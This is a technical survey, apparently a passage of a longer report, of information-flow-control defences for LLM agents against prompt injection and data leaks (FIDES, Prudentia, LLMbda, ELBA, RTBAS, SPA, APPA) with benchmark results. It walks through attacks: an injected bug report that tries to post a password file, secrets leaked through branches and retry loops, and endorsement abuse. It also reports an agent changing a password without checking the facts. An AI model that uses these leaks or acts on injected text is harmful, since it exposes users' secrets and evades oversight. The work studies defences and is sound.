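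An action can obey the policy and still be wrong. One banking task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It decided a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed the change because the context was still trusted.

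The tests provide little evidence about how well FIDES protects secrets. Costa and colleagues created variables only when a result had lower integrity than the context, never because it was more confidential. They also left out constrained decoding, so they did not test the lattice of types. They based confidentiality labels on simple assumptions, such as that an email's senders and recipients may read it. The scores therefore don't show how much work Ana's assistant could complete while hiding Oil Company-A's file from its own planner.

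### Planning to avoid approvals

Companies often ask a person to approve an agent's risky tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of label tracking because they ignored these approvals. The tests compared a protected agent that had to work alone with an unprotected one that would, in real use, often interrupt its user for approval. Label tracking can reduce these interruptions because nobody needs to approve a call that the labels show is safe.

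The follow-up paper introduces Prudentia, an agent that runs on top of FIDES. In FIDES, the model plans without information about the policies until a call fails. Prudentia gives the model the policy for each tool and the label of the model's context. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means relabelling it as trusted. Suppose a harmless email contains ten jobs, each requiring a consequential tool call. Reading the email would normally make the context untrusted, so the user would have to approve every call. By endorsing the email, the user gives one approval instead of ten.

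The researchers repeated the AgentDojo tests and counted each call that broke the policy as one request for approval, assuming the user would grant it. The results for GPT-5 were as follows.

| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
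| Basic with labels, asks only when the policy fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Labels alone removed about a fifth of the approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks, and Prudentia removed most of the rest. The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and required about three times as many approvals. Prudentia also cost more, at about 3.9 cents for a banking task on GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for labels alone, although the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

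On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But these tasks were the easiest case for variables, because the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and it never had to read untrusted text to do either.

Endorsement saves effort by letting one human decision cover several later calls. If the user overlooks an injection in the email with ten jobs, all of those calls proceed as trusted. The evaluation does not measure this risk, because it assumes a person would notice and stop any harmful call. The researchers acknowledge that frequent prompts can lead people to approve without reading, and leave the design of better prompts to future work.

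Prudentia has no matching option to declassify a secret. The researchers thought the decision to release private information depends too much on the situation, so the user should make it for each tool call. Their policy partly undermines this, because it lets a tool send data if either the recipients are permitted to see it or the context is trusted. Suppose Ana endorses an email from Oil Company-A to confirm that it contains no attack. The context stays trusted, so the assistant could now forward the email to Ben without asking her again, even though she vouched only for the email's integrity and did not agree to disclose it.

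### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also describes prototypes for the command-line version of GitHub Copilot and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

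The framework's labels are simpler than those in the research paper. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and another marks them as public, private or "user identity", the highest level, which covers credentials and personal data. Combined data get the more restrictive value of each label. Microsoft's documentation describes no labels that list individual readers, so the framework cannot by itself let Ana read a file while keeping it from Ben. The firm would mark both oil companies' files as private. A tool that may send private data to staff could then send either file to either adviser, and a text combining the two would also be marked private.

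Developers set limits on the tools that send or change data. They can block a tool from running in an untrusted context and give it a maximum confidentiality level. These are the main settings for the whole agent:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `auto_hide_untrusted` | On | Replaces untrusted results with variable names |
| `default_integrity` | Untrusted | Applies to tool output that nobody has labelled |
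| `default_confidentiality` | Public | Applies to tool output that nobody has labelled |
| `block_on_violation` | On | Stops a call that breaks the policy |
| `approval_on_violation` | Off | Asks the user about such a call instead of blocking it |
| `enable_policy_enforcement` | On | If off, the framework tracks labels but blocks nothing |
| `quarantine_chat_client` | None | Chooses the quarantined model; without one, queries return placeholder text |

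Another setting lists tools that may run in an untrusted context. The documentation is unclear about tools that are not on the list and have no limit of their own. In its main example, one such tool runs in an untrusted context, so developers would need to test this case.

Microsoft lists several limitations. The feature works only in Python. Once untrusted text has entered the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the text. An approval prompt shows the tool and the label that caused the problem but little other explanation. The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up. Its answers are always untrusted, and the documentation mentions no equivalent of the lattice of types.

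Labels are also optional. Unlabelled tool output defaults to "untrusted and public", which Microsoft describes as secure because a tool that a developer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open". This is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, where the default is the lowest level, so an unlabelled secret is treated as public.

In the documentation's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and an attacker submits a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The tool that reads files labels its output private, and the commenting tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment. If the developer had forgotten the private label, the password file would count as untrusted and public, and the commenting tool's confidentiality limit would let it through. The commenting tool in the example has no limit on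 untrusted data. Such a limit would block the comment, but only because the file counted as untrusted, not because it was secret. Hiding untrusted results in variables would make the attack harder, but the agent has a tool for opening variables, and the contents would still count as public.

A developer can change the default confidentiality to private. Unlabelled data then cannot leave through a tool that accepts only public data, but the framework will also block harmless output until somebody labels it as public. Microsoft recommends turning enforcement off at first and using the audit log to see which calls the policy would have blocked. This trial can reveal rules that are too strict, but under the original default it cannot reveal an unlabelled secret, because the framework treats the secret as public and logs no violation when a call sends it to a public website.

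## LLMbda: a proof of noninterference for agent programs

FIDES runs every agent through the same planning loop, and its designers aimed for explicit secrecy, which does not cover what an agent's choice of actions reveals. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a stronger property, noninterference, for every program in LLMbda, a small language they designed for writing agents. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. Its programs can query a model, run code that the model writes and call tools. Because the proof covers the whole language, developers don't need a new proof for each agent they write in it.

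### Labels on values and on the conversation

Every value in LLMbda has a label from a lattice that the developer chooses. Most published examples use two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret, so a value with neither is trusted and public. In Garby and colleagues' largest test, each label combines a set of sources with a set of permitted readers. The firm could use such labels to keep its reader sets {Ana} and {Ana, Ben}.

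The conversation with the model has a label too. Sending a message raises that label to the join of its old value and the labels on everything in the message. The model's reply gets the conversation's label. If the reply is code, the code also runs under that label, so nothing it computes can have a lower label. The proof therefore holds whatever the model writes.

So far this is the usual default for agents, but an LLMbda program can also control what the context contains. The operation `fork` runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and restores the original with its old label. The operation `clear` empties the conversation. Together they make a quarantined model, as in this simplified pseudocode:

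```
quarantine(prompt):
    fork:
        clear
        return ask(prompt)

report  = {Ana}: read("Oil Company-A report")
summary = quarantine("Summarize this: " + report)
notice  = ask("Write a note saying the office closes at noon on Friday")

email(Ana, summary)
email(Ben, notice)
```

The summary has the label {Ana}. The report never entered the main conversation, so the notice keeps the label {Ana, Ben} and the program can send both emails. If the program had put the report in the main conversation, the notice would also have the label {Ana}, and an email tool that checks who may read a message would block sending it to Ben.

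In FIDES the quarantined model is a fixed component, whereas in LLMbda it is a short function that a developer can change. The firm could write a version that opens a separate conversation for each client, and the same proof would cover it.

Tools enforce policies by checking labels. A program can test whether a value's label may flow to another label and act on the result, or it can use `assert`, which stops the program if the flow is not allowed. In one example, the email tool asserts that the subject and body are trusted but accepts an untrusted recipient address.

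### The branch not taken

To stop implicit flows, Fenton's method requires every write inside a branch to respect the condition's label. This is simple if the variable being written has a fixed label. A conversation's label can change, so a tracker might instead allow the write and raise that label. The following program, adapted from one by Garby and colleagues, shows why that fails.

```
takeover = {Ana}: does Oil Company-A's file mention a takeover?
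ask("Remember that x = no")
if takeover: ask("Now set x = yes")
answer = ask("What is x?")
```

| Does the file mention a takeover? | Second message | Answer | Label on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Sent | "Yes" | {Ana} |
| No | Not sent | "No" | {Ana, Ben} |

Ben receives the answer only when there is no takeover, so he learns the secret whether or not the answer arrives. A tracker that observes only the current run cannot correct the label in the second row, because nothing secret touched the conversation in that run.

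LLMbda stops the program in the first row instead. The condition has the label {Ana}, which may not flow to a conversation labelled {Ana, Ben}, so the program may not send the message. Garby and colleagues took this rule from Austin and Flanagan's work on ordinary programs. A programmer can avoid the error by raising the conversation's label before the condition, for example by sending the conversation something labelled {Ana}. The answer then has the label {Ana} whether or not there is a takeover.

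According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL lacks this check. CaMeL is an earlier agent design in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while running it.

If the program stops, Ben can still learn one bit from whether he gets an answer, but the program can't leak anything more. Under CaMeL's rules the program continues, so it can leak a longer secret one bit at a time.

### Retry loops

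Code written by a model often fails, and agents usually show the model the error and ask for a new version. If this retry loop is outside the tracked program, the agent can repeat a leak that should have ended the run.

Suppose a number identifies Oil Company-A's takeover target. On each attempt, the generated code reads one binary digit of that number and causes one kind of error for 0 and another for 1. Every attempt fails, so the loop starts again and puts the error message into a prompt with the lowest label. After ten attempts, the prompts contain enough information to identify one company from 1,024, and the labels would still allow the system to send that information to Ben.

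Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's retry loop has this weakness. The loop runs outside the interpreter that checks policies, and each attempt starts with a clean label even though it depends on earlier errors. They add that CaMeL's designers acknowledge the problem and censor the error messages, which reduces the leak but gives no formal guarantee. Even a blank message reveals that the attempt failed, and the number of failures can depend on a secret.

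In LLMbda the retry loop can be part of the program, so labels persist from one attempt to the next. This is safe but inconvenient. If an attempt reads an untrusted web page and then fails, the code for the next attempt is untrusted too, so it cannot run a payment tool.

### Noninterference for a random model

The first version of LLMbda, in February 2026, assumed that a model always gives the same reply to the same conversation. The July version drops this assumption, so the theorem has to compare probabilities. Suppose the assistant tells Ben that Ana is "busy" or "free", and either reply is possible whether or not Oil Company-A's file mentions a takeover. If a mention makes "busy" more likely, Ben can learn about the takeover by asking many times.

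For a given input, let μ(*q*) be the probability that the program finishes with an outcome that looks like *q* to Ben. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs may loop forever or stop with an error. Let ν be the corresponding probabilities for a second input that differs only in secrets. Garby and colleagues call μ and ν compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if some third set of probabilities is at least as large as both for every outcome and still adds up to no more than 1. This is equivalent to

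Σ max(μ(*q*), ν(*q*)) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over all outcomes *q*.

Their main theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, says that changing the secrets always gives compatible results. Write *C* for a conversation, *e* for a program with its data and ⟦*C*, *e*⟧ₘ for the probabilities of what an observer with label *m* sees. The symbol ∼ₘ means that two things look the same to that observer. For every *m*,

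if *C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁, then ⟦*C*₀, *e*₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*C*₁, *e*₁⟧ₘ.

Here are two ways in which a takeover might affect what Ben sees.

| Case | Without a takeover | With a takeover | Sum of the larger values | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different frequencies | busy 0.5, free 0.5 | busy 0.6, free 0.4 | 1.1 | No |
| Some runs stop | busy 0.5, free 0.5 | busy 0, free 0.5, no answer 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |

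The theorem rules out the first case but allows the second, in which the takeover only stops runs that would otherwise have answered "busy". "Termination-insensitive" means that the definition allows leaks of this kind.

Garby and colleagues tried a simpler definition, which ignores unfinished runs and requires equal probabilities among the rest, and found it incorrect. In the second case, "busy" has a probability of 0.5 among finished runs without a takeover and 0 with one. The program would fail this definition even though the secret affected only whether it finished.

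The theorem also limits how much a change of secrets can affect what Ben sees. The statistical distance between μ and ν can be no greater than the average probability that a run doesn't finish. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the second case, the distance and the bound are both 0.25. If every run finishes, the bound is zero and the probabilities must be identical, but the guarantee is weak for a program that often fails to finish. Garby and colleagues note that Smith and Alpízar had already proposed essentially the same property for programs that make random choices.

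The proof uses a second interpreter that skips any computation whose label Ben may not see and returns an empty value. This interpreter never uses the secrets, so it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. Skipping work can only make a program finish more often, so each outcome is at least as likely as under the real interpreter. The second interpreter's probabilities are therefore the third set that compatibility requires.

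The theorem describes only how runs end. A real agent may send emails along the way, and Ben keeps those even if the program later stops. For example, a program could send him numbered messages and loop forever once the number equals a secret. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues examine how leaks through termination can exceed the one bit that the definition might seem to allow, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*. LLMbda's theorem doesn't cover timing either, and *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* reports that attacks through both timing and termination work in practice.

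### Trusting data without releasing secrets

An agent sometimes has to act on untrusted data, such as when a user asks it to pay a bill described in a file. LLMbda's `endorse` operation relabels a value as trusted. It changes only the integrity part of the label, so an endorsed file that only Ana may read still has the label {Ana}.

A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken confidentiality. The same noninterference property holds for an observer whose label restricts which secrets they may see but accepts data of any integrity, no matter what the attacker writes or how often the program endorses it. Swapping the confidentiality and integrity parts of the label gives a matching theorem that declassification, which lowers confidentiality, cannot weaken the integrity guarantee.

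The firm would still need tools with the right policies. If Ana endorses an email from Oil Company-A, an LLMbda email tool that always checks the readers will still refuse to forward it to Ben. A tool with Prudentia's policy, which also allows sending when the context is trusted, would forward it. The theorem would remain true, because the copy in Ben's inbox would carry the label {Ana}. The theorem guarantees that labels are accurate, but the label would not stop Ben from reading the email.

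Endorsement has some protection against misuse. If code comes from an untrusted conversation, anything it endorses remains untrusted, so an attacker can't get around the rule by making the model write `endorse`. The protection fails if the program has already endorsed the attacker's text before the model uses it to write code. Garby and colleagues describe two further restrictions:

- An extra mark records that a program has endorsed a value, and the program stops if it tries to endorse that value again.
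- The program may endorse only values from a fixed list. With *n* choices, the attacker should control at most log₂ *n* bits.

The second restriction resembles the narrow answer types in FIDES. It suits a category such as "invoice" or "complaint", but not an account number, which could be almost anything. Garby and colleagues have not proved a formal bound for the list or fully defined what the extra mark guarantees.

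### What the Lean proof covers

Garby and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. They also wrote the LLMbda interpreter in Lean and proved that it matches the definition of the language. If model replies follow the assumed probabilities, the interpreter produces each outcome with exactly the probability that the definition gives it. An error in the interpreter's label rules, such as the missing check in CaMeL, would have made this proof fail.

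The proof treats the model as a source of random replies whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. A provider that carried information from one customer's conversation into another would violate this assumption. The proof also does not cover the network request that fetches a real reply.

The guarantee assumes that all data sources are inside the program, but real mailboxes and websites are outside it, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. Developers still have to label incoming data correctly and put checks on every tool that can cause harm. If someone labels Oil Company-A's file {Ana, Ben}, the assistant can send it to Ben without violating the theorem. Code around the interpreter can also bring back a leak that the language prevents. For example, a script that reruns a failed LLMbda program with the error message in its prompt would recreate the retry problem.

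### The banking test

Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking environment. Randori's planner writes a program before it sees any untrusted data, and a quarantined model handles untrusted text while the program runs.

Randori also has a practice mode to make retries safe. The planner first tests its code on invented account data, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text, so errors can reveal nothing about the real account. The planner then writes a final version, which runs once on the real data. However, practice does not check labels, so a program may first break a policy during the real run, when it is too late to retry.

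The test combined 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times on each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. A dash means that Garby and colleagues report no result.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 62.5 | 54.2 |
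| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7 | – | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5 | – | 37.5 |

Under attack, Randori completed between 59.5% and 65% of tasks.

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori provides security with essentially no loss in completed tasks, while CaMeL requires a choice between security and task completion. The evidence is limited. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Randori's policies are also less strict than CaMeL's, so part of the difference in results may come from the policies rather than the language. Garby and colleagues describe this as a deliberate simplification. In the published list, for instance, the tool that schedules future payments requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient.

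Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both repetitions of the same combination on GPT-5.2. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner endorsed what it read, so the payment went through. Without endorsement, the policy blocks this attack, but it also blocks the same task when the file has not been tampered with. Labels cannot distinguish the two cases, because the user chose to trust whatever the file contained.

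The other 1,294 results are weaker evidence about labels than they appear. In about two-thirds of the task-and-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the planner would have had no reason to include in its program. Since the planner wrote the program before receiving the attacker's text, these attacks would mostly fail even without label checks. CaMeL with its policies turned off resisted the attack in all but five of 622 completed runs. Each task also involves a single customer's account, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can keep one user's secrets from another, such as Ana's from Ben.

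### Flow control from a Haskell library

LLMbda is new to every model, so the planner needs a long prompt that explains its syntax. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, instead use Haskell, an established language whose type system records which kinds of effects a program may have. In their system, ELBA, a model writes Haskell code, which runs only if the type checker accepts it. Code that tries to write directly to a file or the network has the wrong type, so ELBA rejects it and returns the error to the model.

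A type can also restrict where data comes from. In one example, an agent called ELBA compiles bibliographies. It may write only entries of a sealed type, which it can get only from a trusted database of publications. ELBA wrote 925 citations without inventing any details, while an ordinary agent with web search got details wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations.

ELBA controls information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library with its own published proofs. LIO gives each computation a current label, much like Bell's current level, that rises as the computation reads, and checks that label before each write. Its `toLabeled` function serves the same purpose as `fork` and `clear`: it runs a computation separately and returns a sealed result without raising the caller's label. A sub-agent inside `toLabeled` may still call any tool that its own label permits, whereas the quarantined model in FIDES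 has no tools.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if Haskell's types guarantee a property for ordinary programs, they also guarantee it for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each call to an agent with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of the resulting code and runs it. The guarantee also covers the surrounding application and its retry logic, because they are written in the same language. However, the theorem treats the model as a fixed function, since Zhou and colleagues consider randomness irrelevant to the properties they study. Unlike LLMbda's theorem, it doesn't establish that secrets have no effect on how often each visible answer occurs.

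With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack environment, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. ELBA took about three times as long to run. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies off, so the standard test could not show whether the policies helped.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built a harsher one. Whenever a sub-agent read text containing an attack, the software deleted its original task and gave it only the attacker's text, which made it follow the attacker. They ran the 105 attacks seven times on each model, with these results out of 735:

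| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The perfect scores exclude 29 runs across the whole test that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no violation of the policies. This test is better evidence for label checks than the banking test, because here many attacks succeeded without the checks. However, turning the policies on reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%.

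## Ways to stop labels spreading to everything

Label creep is one reason why agents complete fewer tasks under label policies, and a short calculation shows how severe it can be. Suppose Ben may read each document in the firm's archive with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the assistant builds an answer from 20 documents, the answer's label is the join of all 20 labels, so Ben may read the answer only if he may read every document. The chance of that is

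0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

| Documents behind the answer | Chance that Ben may read it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Real permissions are correlated because documents from one project tend to have the same readers, which raises Ben's chances. But an agent's history grows during a session, so later answers depend on more documents, which lowers his chances.

Often most of those documents make no difference to the answer. If only three of the 20 mattered and the label reflected just those three, Ben's chance would be 73%. But it is hard to find out which three mattered, because nothing in a model's output shows this.

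### Regenerating an answer from fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to drop the labels of documents that did not influence an answer. Their software wraps around an existing model and works in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft using all the retrieved documents.
2. The software looks for lower labels that would still support the draft. For each candidate label, it keeps only the documents at or below that label and measures how likely the model would be to write the same draft from them.
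3. The software picks a label that passes this test and runs the model again on the permitted documents alone.
4. It discards the draft and returns the new answer with the lower label.

Suppose Ana asks for the date of the next public holiday while both the staff calendar and Oil Company-A's file are in the context. The model's draft answer is just as likely with only the calendar in the context, so the software removes Oil Company-A's file, regenerates the answer and labels it {Ana, Ben} instead of {Ana}.

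The test in step 2 uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. A lower label passes if

perplexity with the permitted documents − perplexity with all documents ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. If the typical token has a probability of 0.8 with all the documents and 0.7 without the client file, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.43. With λ = 0.2, which Siddiqui and colleagues used in one test, the software may drop the file.

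The search runs over labels instead of sets of documents, which saves a lot of work when there are few labels. If every document is either public or secret, one test is enough. The search starts from the join of all the labels, moves downwards, and abandons a branch once the draft becomes too unlikely. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that this finds every minimal label if adding documents never makes the draft less likely. With real models, adding irrelevant text can make the draft less likely, so in practice the search is a heuristic.

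### What the choice of documents reveals

Regeneration guarantees that the model cannot copy or paraphrase Oil Company-A's file in the text of its final answer, because it writes that answer without the file. Conventional software removes the file before the second run, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker misled the search or, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, the search chose the wrong documents.

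The software chooses the label separately, by comparing answers produced with and without the secret. Suppose Ana asks whether the drilling company in Aberdeen has found a buyer, and tells the assistant to forward the answer to Ben if the answer's label allows it. The context includes a newspaper report that the company has no buyer yet.

| Oil Company-A's file | Draft | Does the newspaper alone support the draft? | Label on the final answer | Does Ben receive it? |
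|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the drilling company | "No buyer yet" | Yes | {Ana, Ben} | Yes |
| Contains a plan to buy it | "Oil Company-A is buying it" | No | {Ana} | No |

The answer Ben receives in the first row contains nothing from the file. But he can learn whether there is a takeover plan by seeing whether the answer arrives, as in the branching program that LLMbda stops. The wrapper therefore protects the text of an answer but does not achieve noninterference.

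When there are many possible labels, the choice of label can reveal more than one bit. In the largest test by Siddiqui and colleagues, each question had 16,384 possible labels, so a reader who could see which label the software chose might learn up to 14 bits about the restricted documents.

Siddiqui and colleagues relate their method to secure multi-execution, which runs a program once for each label and gives each run only the data its label permits. There, Ben's output always comes from Ben's run, so it cannot depend on anything he may not read. The wrapper does not guarantee this, because which run it returns depends on the full-context draft.

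The leak disappears if the system sets the label in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that when the destination is known, software can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below the required label. If Ana says at the start that the answer is for Ben, the assistant never opens the client file. Ben then gets "no buyer yet" whether or not a takeover is planned, so the answer may be false but reveals nothing from the file.

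The search is most useful when nobody knows where an answer will go, such as when a system stores answers for reuse or people may later forward an email. In those cases, the firm could choose the documents by a rule that uses only the question and the labels, much as a simulatable auditor decides whether to refuse without consulting the secret.

### How well the search works

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on three datasets of their own, using Meta's Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. In the first dataset, each question concerned made-up personal records spread over 14 documents with different labels. The second had 240 pairs of news articles, each pairing a trusted article with an untrusted one. The third had 40 conversations with a tool-using agent, 20 of which allowed a lower label.

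| Test | Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | Questions for which the search found exactly the right set of minimal labels | 86% | 86% |
| News articles | Labels lowered correctly, where possible | 57% | 39% |
| Agent conversations | Labels lowered correctly, where possible | 85% | 95% |

Asking the model which documents it had used worked much less well on the personal records, with 2% correct for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. In the agent conversations, which had only two labels, the larger model got 80% correct. All the search's results depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between datasets.

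In the news test, when the smaller model's search lowered the label, it dropped an article that the answer needed in about 23% of cases. If the system regenerates the answer, this error makes the answer worse but doesn't cause a leak. Without regeneration, it would be a security failure, because the system would attach the lower label to a draft that still contained information from the dropped article. Even a 1% error rate would then be too high for confidential files, because the chance of at least one wrong label in 100 answers would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

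For the wrapper as designed, the error rate that matters for secrecy is how often changing only the secret changes the chosen label. The experiments did not measure this.

An attacker can also make the search useless by planting distracting untrusted documents, so that no lower label supports the draft. Conversely, if a trusted colleague repeats a claim from an untrusted website, the colleague's message supports the answer by itself, and the software can drop the website.

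### Screening the history before each step

The search needs a finished draft and may need many extra model calls. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts which parts of the history are relevant to an agent's next step before the agent takes it. The system divides the history into labelled regions, and a screener picks out the relevant ones. It then joins their labels, blanks out every region whose label is not at or below the join, and asks the model for its next tool calls. The user must approve any call that breaks the policy.

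Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the whole history, divided into numbered regions, and lists the regions that matter. The other lets the agent write a preliminary message, then uses a small open model to estimate how much each region contributed to it. The estimate is based on attention scores, which reflect how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. A trained classifier turns the scores into yes-or-no decisions and was right 81% of the time on test data.

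Attention scores alone would be a poor basis for a guarantee. In a preliminary study, most irrelevant regions scored below 0.2, but so did about 14% of the regions that GPT-4o's tool calls depended on and 44% of those that Claude's depended on.

As with the wrapper, Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the model never receives what the screener left out. This argument covers the content of tool calls but, again, not the choice of regions. Both screeners work from the full history, so a secret can affect which regions they keep and therefore which calls the agent makes.

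The published algorithm also has a problem when the agent replies to the user. It prepares a redacted history but passes the unredacted one to the model, and the reply still gets the screener's label. This may be a misprint, but software that followed it literally could put a secret in a reply labelled public, and later steps would treat that reply as safe to send. RTBAS treats unlabelled regions as public and trusted, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving unlabelled documents the highest label.

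On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policies. It did not track one injection because the text containing it was labelled as trusted. Under attack, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended one, but without attacks its completion rate fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Completion fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener, because those tasks often required the agent to act on untrusted websites. In these tests, RTBAS skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user to approve them. Screening roughly doubled the cost and time of a banking task.

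A second test is closer to the firm's problem. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks in which an agent shops, books flights or handles payments with private data already in its history. The agent should ask the user before making a tool call that discloses private data, and otherwise proceed without asking.

| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary request for approval | Tasks with a missing request |
|---|---|---|
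| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0 | 19 |
| Language-model screener | 3 | 4 |
| Attention screener | 6 | 4 |

A missing request here should mean that the system hid data the task needed, such as a card number for a booking, so the task may fail but nothing leaks. The four missing requests out of 37 (11%) therefore only make the system less useful, as long as redaction works. If a system used the screener only to assign labels and left the history intact, the same 11% would be a leak rate. The language-model screener identified the exact categories of private data in a call 70% of the time. The attention screener did so 57% of the time, about as often as a baseline that assumes every call discloses everything in the history.

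Zhong and colleagues also claim that the search by Siddiqui and colleagues would need 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical lattice of four to six levels. That would be the worst case for four to six labels with no flow allowed between any of them. If the levels are ranked in a single order, as military levels are, the search needs at most one test per level.

### Planning first and storing results out of sight

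Another way to limit label creep is to keep the strict join but put less into the planner's context. FIDES does this within a task by hiding results in variables, and *SPA* extends the idea across requests. SPA's planner runs once per request, before any tool runs, and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Software then works out the labels for the whole plan, including labels that come from conditions. If any step would break the policy, the software rejects the plan; otherwise the plan runs exactly as written.

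SPA stores each result with its label. For later requests, the planner receives a description of the result but not its contents. If Ana saves a summary of Oil Company-A's file on Monday, the planner's input on Tuesday shows only that the summary exists. Any step that uses the summary takes on its label, {Ana}, but the rest of Tuesday's plan can keep lower labels. The description must not reveal secrets, so "client summary" would be safer than "takeover plan".

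Because the label check happens before any tool runs, a rejection cannot depend on what a tool would have returned. SPA also never sends the planner the reason a plan failed, so the planner cannot keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes.

This approach keeps a fixed rule and doesn't estimate influence, but it blocks a lot of legitimate work. For example, a user asks an agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The account number comes from outside the organisation, so an attacker could have chosen it. A strict integrity policy blocks the payment whether or not the invoice is genuine.

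To test such delayed attacks, SPA's designers turned AgentDojo tasks into sequences of related requests.

| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Attacks that succeeded with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Sequences of requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Label checks cut the number of completed tasks by over 40% in both tests, mostly because integrity rules rejected plans that acted on outside data. Storage caused little of the loss. When a later request needed an earlier result that was available, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without. A fixed rule should not fail at random, so the 0.2% of attacks that succeeded need an explanation, such as a wrong label, a gap in a policy or an error in the benchmark's scoring. For SPA, the important error rate is how often people mislabel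 tools and data.

### Recovering after a blocked call

*APPA* also keeps the strict join, but gives an agent ways to continue after the policy blocks a call. Reading more documents can never help, because each one can only shrink the set of permitted readers or lower the level of trust. APPA's designers prove this and list the changes that can help:

- The agent can complete a required earlier step, such as a review, if that was what the policy found missing.
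- An authority can approve the call. This may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the developer limits in advance what it may approve.
- Approved software can transform the data, for example by removing personal details, or can assign a label to data that had none.
- The agent can do the reading in a temporary branch, so that the main context keeps its old label.

When a call is blocked, APPA searches the combinations of these changes and reports any that would unblock it. If Ana's assistant has read Oil Company-A's file and then tries to email Ben, only an approval or a transformation can unblock the email. An approval covers that exact message and leaves the session's label unchanged, so the next email to Ben needs a new approval. An injected instruction can make the model request approval, but it cannot expand what the authority may grant.

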